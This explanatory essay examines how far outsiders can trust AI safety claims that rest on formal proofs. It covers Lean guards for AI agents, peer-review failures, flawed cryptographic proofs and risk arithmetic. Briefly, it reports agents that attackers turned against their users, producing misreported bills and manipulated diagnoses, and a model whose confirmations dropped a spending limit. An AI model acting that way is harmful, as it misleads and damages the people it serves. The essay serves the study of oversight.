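# Trusting AI safety arguments built on formal proofs that few people can check

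## What a formal proof is and which AI safety claims rest on one

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a fixed logical language so that a computer program can check every step. Mathematicians use formal proofs to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that a chip or program does what its designers intended. Researchers and companies now also base claims about AI safety on mathematical proofs, some formal and some in ordinary prose. A proof may support the claim that a system is safe, or that nobody can show it to be safe.

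Few people can judge such a claim. Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, estimates that at most 1% of mathematicians, computing professionals, engineers and scientists use a *proof assistant*, the software in which people write and check formal proofs. That is fewer than 300,000 people out of more than 30 million. The figure is rough, and Farmer thinks the true share is probably far lower. Everyone else who relies on a formal proof has to take some of it on trust.

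### The basic terms

An *axiom* is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof, such as the rule that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. A *theorem* is a statement that follows from the axioms by logic, such as the fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Many theorems also need an *assumption*, a condition that may or may not hold in a given case. Pythagoras's theorem assumes a right angle, and it gives the wrong length for a triangle without one. The assumptions in a safety claim are usually weaker than the axioms, since an error in a rule like the one about adding zero is unlikely to cause an accident.

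An *informal proof* is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a human reader has to judge it. An example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, every prime factor of the result is a prime missing from the list. A trained reader fills in the steps this leaves out, such as why the result has a prime factor at all. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes informal proofs as giving only the key intermediate conclusions, while formal proofs concentrate on the reasons for moving from one to the next.

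A *formal proof* states every step, so the reader has nothing to fill in. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recalls the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago: a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement "B" that follows from two earlier lines, "A" and "if A, then B". For example, if one line is "n is divisible by 4" and another is "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", a later line may be "n is even". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to publish an article in this form, which is unbearably long-winded for people. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq make something close to it practical by keeping track of the details.

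Applying a proof to a machine requires a *specification* and a *world model*. A specification is the mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, for example that total spending never exceeds 100. A world model is the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that the theorem is about, for example an account whose balance changes only when an agent buys something. The proof is useful only if both are right. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that, for ordinary software, someone must specify how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it does.

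### Four kinds of safety claim

Proofs appeal to people who worry about AI because they are hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their whole case in *Provably safe systems* on this. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, so people could accept a proof from an AI they do not trust if they check it with a program they do trust. As an example, they mention a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines long.

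Four kinds of claim draw on proofs:

- Developers prove that software around an AI system, such as a guard that approves or blocks its actions, meets a specification.
- Some researchers propose AI systems that would come with a proof of safety relative to a world model, a programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named and defined.
- Theorists derive how any rational agent must behave, for instance from the coherence theorems, which link consistent choices to the maximising of expected utility.
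- Other theorists derive that no method can verify safety in general, often from Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide for every other program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

Verified software has produced the most results so far. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, a team at Google DeepMind used AI agents to write more than six million lines of Lean about the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. Guards are also already on the market. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a gateway that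 blocks every action an AI agent tries to take through it unless a policy allows the action. Customers write those policies in a language that other programs can analyse.

All of these proofs concern conventional code, not the neural network inside an AI model, whose behaviour is what most people have in mind when they ask whether AI is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says formal verification gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but also says that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave.

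### A purchasing agent with a budget of 100

An example small enough to prove in full raises most of the difficulties. An AI agent buys supplies for a company and may spend at most 100 in total. A guard, which is a short program between the agent and the payment system, keeps a record T of the money already spent. T starts at 0. When the agent proposes a purchase at price p, the guard approves it if T + p is at most 100, and T becomes T + p. Otherwise the guard refuses, and T doesn't change. If T is 60, the guard refuses a purchase at 70, because 60 + 70 = 130, but approves one at 40, because 60 + 40 = 100.

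*Theorem.* However many purchases the agent proposes, and whatever their prices, T never exceeds 100.

The proof is by induction, showing first that the statement holds at the start and then that no single step can make it false. Tₙ denotes the record after n proposals.

*Start.* T₀ = 0, and 0 ≤ 100.

*Step.* Suppose that Tₙ ≤ 100 and that the next proposal has price p.

- If the guard approves, then Tₙ + p ≤ 100, since that is the condition for approval. The new record Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ + p, so Tₙ₊₁ ≤ 100.
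- If the guard refuses, the record does not change. Then Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ, which is at most 100 by supposition.

The statement therefore holds after 0 proposals, hence after 1, hence after 2, and so on for every n. That completes the proof.

This is an informal proof. A formal version would also have to specify what type of number a price is and that approving and refusing are the only two possibilities. It would take perhaps a dozen lines of Lean.

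In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built such a guard for AI agents that handle customer accounts. They wrote the rules in Lean and proved that the guard approves an action only if the rules permit it. In one example, an account has 60 spent out of 100 and a proposed payment of 70, which the software can cut to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. On a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, agents without the guard carried out at least 33 actions that the rules forbid, while agents with it carried out none.

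### Five questions to ask of the result

Suppose the company now announces that it has proved its purchasing agent cannot overspend. Anyone who wants to rely on the announcement has five questions to ask.

1. Is the proof valid?
2. Is the checker sound?
3. Is the statement the claim that the company announced?
4. Does the running system match the model?
5. Does the result support the safety conclusion that people draw from it?

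A proof is valid if every step follows from what came before. A patient reader can check this for the budget theorem in a few minutes. One wrong sign would invalidate the proof. For example, a guard that computed T − p would approve a first purchase of 1,000, and the approval step would no longer follow. Errors this small also get into serious work. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and a sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had none, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena.

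When a program checks a proof, readers have to trust the program. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false conclusion; an unsound one might accept a "proof" that T never exceeds 50 when it can. Lean has had a soundness bug, according to Xena. The small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step is called the kernel. One safeguard is to write several versions of the kernel in different programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

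A valid proof and a sound checker do not guarantee that the theorem means what people intended. Suppose the manager intended a limit of 100 per year, but the programmer wrote a guard that resets T to zero every month. T never exceeds 100, as the theorem states, yet the agent can spend 1,200 in a year. Checking software cannot catch this because, as *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes, formal verification does not rule out errors in translation between the formal statement and the intended one. Specialists make such errors too. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) describes an early attempt to formalise a classic theorem about prime numbers in Isabelle, using a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied. The proof went through but established nothing about actual primes. For *LEANGUARD*, an AI tool drafted the rules from a written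 policy and people corrected them by hand. Sankar and colleagues state that their proofs would not catch a mistake or omission at that stage.

The model contains only prices and a record, but real payments involve more. If the bank adds a 2% fee, purchases priced at 100 in total cost 102. If the agent can use a second account with its own guard, it can spend 200. Refunds are a worse problem. The proof doesn't require prices to be positive, so a programmer may well enter a refund as a negative price, and the theorem still holds. If the agent spends 90, records a refund of 50, and spends another 60, the record stands at 100. But if the shop never pays the refund, 150 has left the account.

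Sankar and colleagues attach two conditions of this kind to their own guarantee. The guard's information must reflect the true state of the accounts, and every consequential action must pass through the guard. The first condition failed in their experiments. A separate AI model replaced the screen where customers confirm a payment, and some of its confirmations were wrong, including one kind that dropped the payment limit the customer had set, so the guard correctly applied its rules to bad information.

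Even when a model matches the system perfectly, a proof may not establish what people mean by safety. An agent that keeps to its budget can still buy the wrong things or give a supplier the company's passwords. In a second set of tests, Sankar and colleagues had attackers try to turn guarded agents against their users, and 289 of the attacks succeeded. In none of these did the guard let through an action that changed any data. The harm was in what the agents wrote, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis, and the specification did not cover text. Press reports also overstate what has been proved. Tom's Hardware described the DeepMind proof as "meaning Signal is safe", but the proof concerns the cryptographic code in one compiled version of one library. A Signal user also depends on the rest of the application and on an uncompromised phone.

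### Why the outsider's position differs

A specialist who doubts a result can run the checker again, read the definitions, look for a counterexample, or rebuild the argument by another route. An *outsider*, someone who must decide whether to rely on a proof but cannot follow it, can do none of these things. A regulator must decide whether to license a trading system, a funder whether to back a research programme, and an engineer whether to build on a verified library. Much of the harm from a mistake falls on people who have never heard of the theorem.

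Some formal proofs are now too long for even experts to check step by step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that he had found with Claude and that runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean. No human can read that much, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. The best confirmation available came from the non-profit that develops Lean, which ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence". A mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) says that believing a result because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority".

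Some papers make their claims directly to outsiders. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proposes a Lean guard for AI agents that trade on financial markets and promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" under several named American regulations. The preprint later explains that an AI model translates the firm's rules from English into Lean, and it identifies this translation as the system's primary vulnerability. A regulator who read only the abstract would come away with the promise of certainty and miss the weakness that a specialist would check first.

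Yet a regulator who cannot follow the mathematics can still find problems in the rules being formalized. One of Rashie's example rules forbids trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. This could limit each trade or the day's trades combined. If it limits each trade, ten trades can use up all the capital the firm had that morning. Lean would accept either version. Spotting the ambiguity requires experience with trading rules but no knowledge of formal logic. Similarly, an accountant who has never seen a proof by induction may be the best person to ask about the purchasing agent's card fees, refunds and second account.

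## How often accepted proofs turn out wrong, and what peer review catches

People who can't tell whether a proof is valid usually rely on someone else's check. A program does most of the checking for a formal proof. But many of the proofs behind AI safety claims are informal, and the usual check for those is peer review. Before publishing a paper, a journal asks specialists, called referees, to read it and advise whether to accept it.

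### What a referee checks

A referee has to judge whether a result is new, interesting enough for the journal, and correct. Checking correctness takes by far the longest. Referees usually work unpaid and have their own research to do, so few go through a long proof line by line. Most read the theorem closely, follow the overall strategy, and work through the steps that look new or suspicious. They tend to accept routine calculations, and they rarely re-prove the earlier theorems a paper relies on. In the comments on Aaronson's *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, a theoretical computer scientist's blog post listing errors in his own work, one reader recalls many reviewers admitting that they read just enough of a technical paper to get the idea.

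Aaronson replies that significant errors surface anyway once people care enough about a paper to teach it or build on it, so if a major error goes unnoticed for decades, nobody cared about that part of the paper. This is a reasonable defence of mathematics as a whole, but it is less reassuring about a safety proof. A company's product may depend on a theorem that no other mathematician has any reason to build on, and an attacker may be the first person with a reason to look for errors in it.

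Referees do catch serious mistakes. Brent (2021), in *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors*, recalls that Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993 and that a referee, Nick Katz, then found a gap in it. Wiles and a former student needed more than a year to repair it. But in the 1880s, Henri Poincaré won a royal prize for an essay on the motion of three bodies that contained an error, which destroyed its main conclusion, the stability of the solar system. Three eminent mathematicians had judged the essay and missed the error. Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor, found the trouble while preparing the essay for print, when he kept asking about passages he couldn't follow. He remarked that he would have called it a great mistake at once if the author had been anyone else. By the time Poincaré admitted the error, the journal had printed the essay and begun to send it out.

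Authors can post papers on a preprint server such as arXiv without peer review. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they don't check whether it is correct. Much AI safety theory appears in even less formal places, mainly two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where authors publish at once and readers respond with votes and comments. A good commenter may find an error within hours, faster than any journal, but nobody has a duty to check anything. If a proof there has drawn no objections, an outsider can't tell whether several experts went through it and found nothing wrong or none of them read past the introduction.

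Where a proof is published is weak evidence for or against its correctness. Brent points out that many false results have appeared in refereed journals, while Grigori Perelman published his celebrated proof of the Poincaré conjecture only on a preprint server.

### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often accepted proofs turn out to be wrong. The best-known collection of cases, *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, separates flawed proofs of true theorems from proofs of theorems that were false. The first kind is far more common.

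One of Gwern's examples is the collected papers of David Hilbert. The editors found so many errors in them that they hired a young mathematician, Olga Taussky-Todd, to correct them. She spent three years on the work and repaired all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems. Gwern also cites Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews mathematics papers and remarked that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match, is also true but had faulty proofs. According to Brent, Kempe published one in 1879 and Tait another in 1880, and each stood for 11 years before anyone noticed that it was wrong. Mathematicians proved the theorem in 1976.

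Gwern concedes that his evidence is entirely anecdotal, but its most obvious bias works against his conclusion. A single counterexample exposes a false theorem, whereas a true theorem has no counterexamples, so someone has to find the faulty step in a bad proof of it. Bad proofs of true theorems should therefore be harder to notice, yet they make up most of his collection.

Safety proofs don't justify the same comfort. Mathematicians mostly try to prove things they have good reason to believe, because the statement holds in many special cases or fits what they know of the field. Those reasons remain even if the proof fails. A company trying to prove its new system safe may have no such reasons, because it picks the statement it would like to be true.

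False theorems also spread to later papers. Brent describes a refereed 2016 paper by Vassilev-Missana containing an equation that links a sum over all the prime numbers to a sum over all the whole numbers. In 2021 Léo Agélas used the same equation in a claimed proof of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, a major problem in number theory. Brent tested the equation by setting its variable to 2. The left side is then 1.2158542 and the right side is 1.2230397, so the equation is false and Agélas's proof fails. This check takes a small program and no understanding of the argument, but apparently neither the first paper's referees nor Agélas had tried it.

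Attempts to measure an error rate directly now use AI. In the largest, Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated system over tens of thousands of mathematics papers from arXiv. For each result, the system attempts its own proof, compares it with the one in the paper, and returns a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". The rates varied by field:

| Field | Papers analysed by Rivin | Papers flagged | Rate |
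|---|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 55 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 2,347 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 2,271 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 228 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 16 | 3.6% |

These figures measure how often the system reported an error, but Rivin does not estimate how often those reports were right. There are signs that many were wrong. The system flagged seven papers by Leonhard Euler, and its verdict on four of them was "both wrong", meaning that the detector's own mathematics had also failed. Rivin's paper contains an error where it disputes Euler's claim about series with gaps in their exponents. It describes the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on as having "unbounded gaps", but those gaps are never larger than 2.

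The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Rivin reports over 37,000 papers in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, but the table adds up to about 49,000. The error rate for category theory is 6.1% in the table and 0% in parts of the discussion. The 0% comes from Rivin's first version, which covered only 93 papers in that field.

A modest number of false alarms would make such a survey useless as an estimate. If 2% of papers contain a serious error, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 8% of the sound papers, it will flag 1.6% + 7.8% = 9.4% of all papers. That is close to the rates in the table, yet about five out of six flags would be wrong. If instead 20% of papers contain an error and the detector finds half of them with no false alarms, it will flag 10%, so nearly the same result is consistent with a true rate of 2% or 20%. The remedy is for people to check a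 sample of the flags. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a similar study of published AI papers, did this with a checker built on GPT-5. Mathematical mistakes, including flawed proofs and wrong formulas, made up 54% of the problems it found.

Estimates from people who know the literature well differ enormously. Aaronson thinks that of the 80 or so papers accepted by each of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, typically none or one has to be withdrawn completely, which is at most about 1%. Boas put the figure at half. Much of the difference arises because Aaronson is counting papers that nobody could save, while Boas was counting proofs that failed as written. Someone relying on a safety proof should also worry about errors that can be repaired, since the system may already be running by the time someone repairs the proof.

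### A trusted author and an exhausted panel

In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described how he stopped trusting his own proofs. In the early 1990s he had written a paper that became part of the basis of his field. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on it in Princeton, where another Fields medallist, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Only then did Voevodsky discover that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for everything that depended on the original.

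Voevodsky thought this was a general problem rather than bad luck. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, is "hardly ever checked in detail". Those seminars had many specialist readers, but each could assume that the others had checked the lemma, so their number is weak evidence of how many actually had.

Voevodsky's other example is worse, because someone did object. In 1991 he and Michael Kapranov published a theorem about the classification of abstract shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper with a counterexample, but he could not point to the faulty step in the original proof, so it was unclear which paper was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had strong reputations by then, and nobody pressed them. Other mathematicians quietly avoided the result, but an outsider would have found a published theorem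 by a Fields medallist and no retraction. Voevodsky himself believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013, some 22 years after publication, when he accepted that Simpson had been right. He responded by turning to proof assistants.

Peer review can also fail to settle whether a proof is correct, as happened with the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that took up about 300 pages and relied on about three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most prestigious journal in the field, appointed a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it. The editor told Hales that the referees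 would never be able to certify it, because they had run out of energy.

The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway. Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he started a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof, which he and a large team completed in 2014. The original proof was right in substance, although Hales and several colleagues had to publish a list of corrections along the way. The panel was unusually candid in giving a probability. Most referees only recommend accepting or rejecting a paper, and readers of the published version see only that the journal accepted it.

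### Security proofs that stood for years

Cryptography offers the closest parallel to a safety proof. A cryptographer who designs an encryption scheme usually publishes a theorem that no attacker with realistic resources can break it. The proof is typically a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable, or break a simpler component that they already trust. Companies then build products that rely on the theorem, and people with strong motives look for ways around it.

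In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a method of scrambling a message before encrypting it with a system such as RSA. Cryptographers widely believed that its proof covered even attackers who can submit encrypted messages of their choosing and see how they decrypt, and standards bodies adopted the method. Victor Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that the proof had a gap. He also showed that no proof of the usual type could establish the claim for every encryption function in the class it covered.

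Shoup and, separately, a group led by Eiichiro Fujisaki found that OAEP is still secure when combined with RSA specifically, because RSA has algebraic properties that the original proof did not use. Shoup wrote that this was so "essentially by accident, rather than by design". For seven years, engineers had correctly believed that their systems were secure, but on the basis of a flawed proof.

OCB2, which Rogaway published in 2004, is a method for encrypting messages that also lets the recipient detect tampering. It came with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization included it in a standard in 2009. In 2018, 14 years after its publication, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of a single suitable message can forge another that the recipient will accept as genuine. Within weeks, other researchers extended the attack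 to reading secret messages.

The proof misapplied a correct theorem about one of OCB2's components. The component is secure only if the scheme follows certain restrictions when calling it. One part of OCB2 broke those restrictions, but the proof assumed that the whole scheme followed them. A referee who checked the theorem would have found nothing wrong with it.

A valid proof can also give no protection. Aaronson and Paul Christiano designed a form of quantum money, meant to be impossible to counterfeit. They proved that nobody could forge it efficiently unless an efficient quantum algorithm existed for a certain algebraic problem, which seemed unlikely. Researchers including Christiano later broke the scheme. Because the proof was correct, the break implies that such an algorithm exists. The mistake was assuming that it didn't, and no referee could have settled that by reading the proof.

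### More proofs than referees can read

All of these failures date from a time when writing a proof took much longer than reading one. AI systems have reversed that. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on problems in optimisation and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. In a few weeks the agents produced so many notes, drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expect a full review to take them months. They found no major error in the part they had checked. They worry because every system of publication assumes that authors have checked their own work before anyone else sees it. When authors can't keep up with their output, that check doesn't happen, and referees were never meant to replace it.

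OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 are the largest case so far. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If two referees each spent a week on every manuscript, reviewing the batch would take nearly 28 years of expert work.

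OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts over a sign error less than 24 hours after publishing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. The withdrawals make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, and the withdrawals and revisions together make up 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody had yet read most of the manuscripts carefully.

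Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, running the same audit a few days earlier could have kept it from publishing three false claims.

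Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae. He also expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about the majority, which have not been checked in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his own field. Infobae reports that he thought only seven were relevant and that only one had been formally verified.

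Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have rejected it immediately. A journal rejects a paper that experts can't follow, even if its theorem is true, but on a public repository the paper stays up as a claimed result until someone finds a specific error. This has moved the burden of proof from the author to the reader.

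In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results under the title *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all with formal proofs of their principal theorems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 reports on the ten chapters and found no surviving confirmed error in any main result. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because three of the chapters had only one report each and several reports accepted parts of the argument without deriving them again. For Chapter 8, on the volume of convex shapes, one reviewer judged the reasoning too compressed to verify independently, and the audit classes the chapter as "verification incomplete".

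The audit includes one false alarm, an early report's claim that a formula in Chapter 6 had its meaning reversed. The reviewer reasoned correctly but was working from a faulty copy of the formula. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection and kept a record of it. They also disclose that they organised the project, contributed to the reports, and used AI to help write the audit, so they do not present it as an independent certification.

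OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an earlier test on ten research problems and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI initially thought one of its proof attempts was probably right, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that the company reassessed it after experts criticised it.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones, and that this puts growing pressure on the review system. A working group published the declaration in June 2026, the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. The working group asks mathematicians to disclose which tools they used, to supply formal proofs where feasible, and to accept that human authors remain responsible for correctness. It asks professional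 societies to consider requiring a human explanation of the central arguments in AI-generated work, or an outside review before submission. It advises policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

Most of these recommendations would help an outsider. A named person who answers for a proof has a reason to check it, and readers who know how it was produced have a better idea where to look for errors. The demand that results keep being published in peer-reviewed venues is harder to meet because the same referees would have more work. The recommendations on formal proofs and on review before submission are more promising because whoever produced the proof would do more of that work.

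### What a possible flaw does to a small risk

Suppose a developer publishes an argument that its system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. How much should the possibility of a mistake in the argument change that figure? Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted partly by claims that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth:

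P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound (its premises are true and its steps are valid). P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure the developer publishes. P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is flawed. The formula weights each probability by how likely that case is and adds them up.

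An argument is unsound if it has a flaw anywhere, including in its premises. Gwern quotes a story by the mathematician Richard Hamming, whom a physicist asked to check a calculation of the probability that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed correct but that he couldn't vouch for the physical formulas behind it. The physicist said he only wanted the arithmetic checked. Hamming had done roughly what a referee does, but the argument would still have been unsound if the formulas were wrong.

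Suppose now that there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument is flawed, which is the doubt that the referees of the Kepler proof were left with after four years. And suppose that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 10%. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00000099 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the published figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would still be about one in a thousand even if the developer improved the argument to yield one in a billion.

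The 1% and the 10% are guesses, and other guesses would change the conclusion a great deal. If the chance of a flaw is 0.01% and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1%, the second term is also one in a million, and the total is only twice the published figure. A critic could fairly complain that the formula replaces a number backed by an argument with an unsupported one.

But leaving out the second term amounts to guessing that it is zero, which nobody would defend. If a flawed argument means a 10% chance of disaster, an overall risk near one in a million requires the chance of a flaw to be at most about one in 100,000. Nothing known about informal proofs supports a figure that low. Even by the most forgiving measure available, Aaronson's rough count of completely withdrawn papers, the rate could be as high as one in 80. An outsider can therefore reject "one in a million" as an overall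 estimate without knowing the true number.

P(X|not A) is often the easier of the two unknowns to think about, because it amounts to asking how risky the system would look if nobody had written the proof. Testing, past performance and experience with similar systems all help answer that without requiring mathematics. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the proof lowers P(X|not A) directly. In the example above, if such a safeguard cut the chance of disaster given a flaw from 10% to 0.1%, and the chance of a flaw in the proof stayed at 1%, the total chance of disaster would fall from about one in a thousand to about one in 90,000.

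## How a computer checks a proof and what must still be trusted

Unlike the referees of the Kepler proof, a program that checks a formal proof does not get tired. In Lean, that program is the kernel, and it mainly repeats one kind of comparison many times.

### A statement is a type and a proof is a term

Every expression in Lean has a *type*, which records what kind of thing it is. The number 60 has the type `Nat`, for natural number, and a function that turns one natural number into another has the type `Nat → Nat`. A logical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression, or *term*, of that type. "If A, then B" is the type `A → B`, so a proof of it is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

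Here is a complete theorem about the purchasing agent's guard, in three lines of Lean:

```lean
theorem stays_within (Approved WithinBudget : Prop)
    (rule : Approved → WithinBudget) (a : Approved) : WithinBudget :=
  rule a
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two statements, which stand for "the guard approved the purchase" and "the new total is at most 100". `Prop` is Lean's type for statements. The second line assumes `rule`, a proof that approval implies staying within the budget, and `a`, a proof that the guard approved. The statement to prove follows the last colon. The third line is the proof, which applies `rule` to `a`.

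The kernel checks it as follows:

1. `rule` has the type `Approved → WithinBudget`, so it needs a term of type `Approved`.
2. `a` has the type `Approved`, so it fits.
3. `rule a` therefore has the type `WithinBudget`.
4. The theorem asks for a term of type `WithinBudget`, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the last line were just `a`, the kernel would reject the proof, because `a` has type `Approved` and the theorem requires `WithinBudget`.

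Sometimes the kernel has to calculate before it can compare two expressions. To check that 60 + 40 matches 100, it first works out the sum. Proofs by induction need one more rule. A proof that something holds for every n is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof for that n. This rule lets an author build such a function from a proof for 0 and a method for turning a proof for n into a proof for n + 1. These are the start and the step in the budget theorem's proof.

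### Why it does not matter who found the proof

Almost nobody writes long terms by hand. Lean users or AI systems write short commands, called tactics, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator searches for a term that does what they asked. The user, the AI system or the elaborator may make mistakes, but the kernel checks the finished term from scratch, so a reader can believe the result without trusting the elaborator. In a discussion among Lean users, Carneiro (2024) described the kernel as a backup in case the elaborator, which is much bigger and more likely to have bugs, gets something wrong.

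Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort. If someone suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer, whether it came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a liar. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) likewise say that checking an AI-written proof settles whether it is correct, however the AI arrived at it.

The reader's trust still has to go somewhere, and it goes to everything that the check relies on.

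### The trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything that the check does not cover but that must be correct for the checked result to hold. For a Lean proof, it has five main parts.

- **The axioms.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, lets them pick a member of any non-empty collection, even without a rule for picking.
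- **The kernel.** A bug in it could let a false statement through.
- **The compiler, if the proof takes a shortcut.** A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. A tactic called `native_decide` runs compiled code and treats the answer as proved. The software company noze points out, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, that this adds the compiler to the code a reader must trust.
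- **The hardware and the operating system.** A faulty chip could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance.
- **The file that states the theorem.** The kernel confirms that the proof establishes whatever this file states, which may not be what the author announced.

Anyone who can choose axioms to suit a theorem can prove anything. A company that can't prove its guard keeps to the budget, for example, could add that claim as an axiom, and the proof would then take one line. Kang and Kim therefore require the axioms to be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove.

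### Unfinished proofs and extra axioms

Lean users often build a proof out of order, so Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for any missing piece. Someone proving the budget theorem might finish the case where the guard refuses, write `sorry` for the case where it approves, and come back to it later. Lean gives a warning but accepts the file, along with every later theorem that uses the unfinished one.

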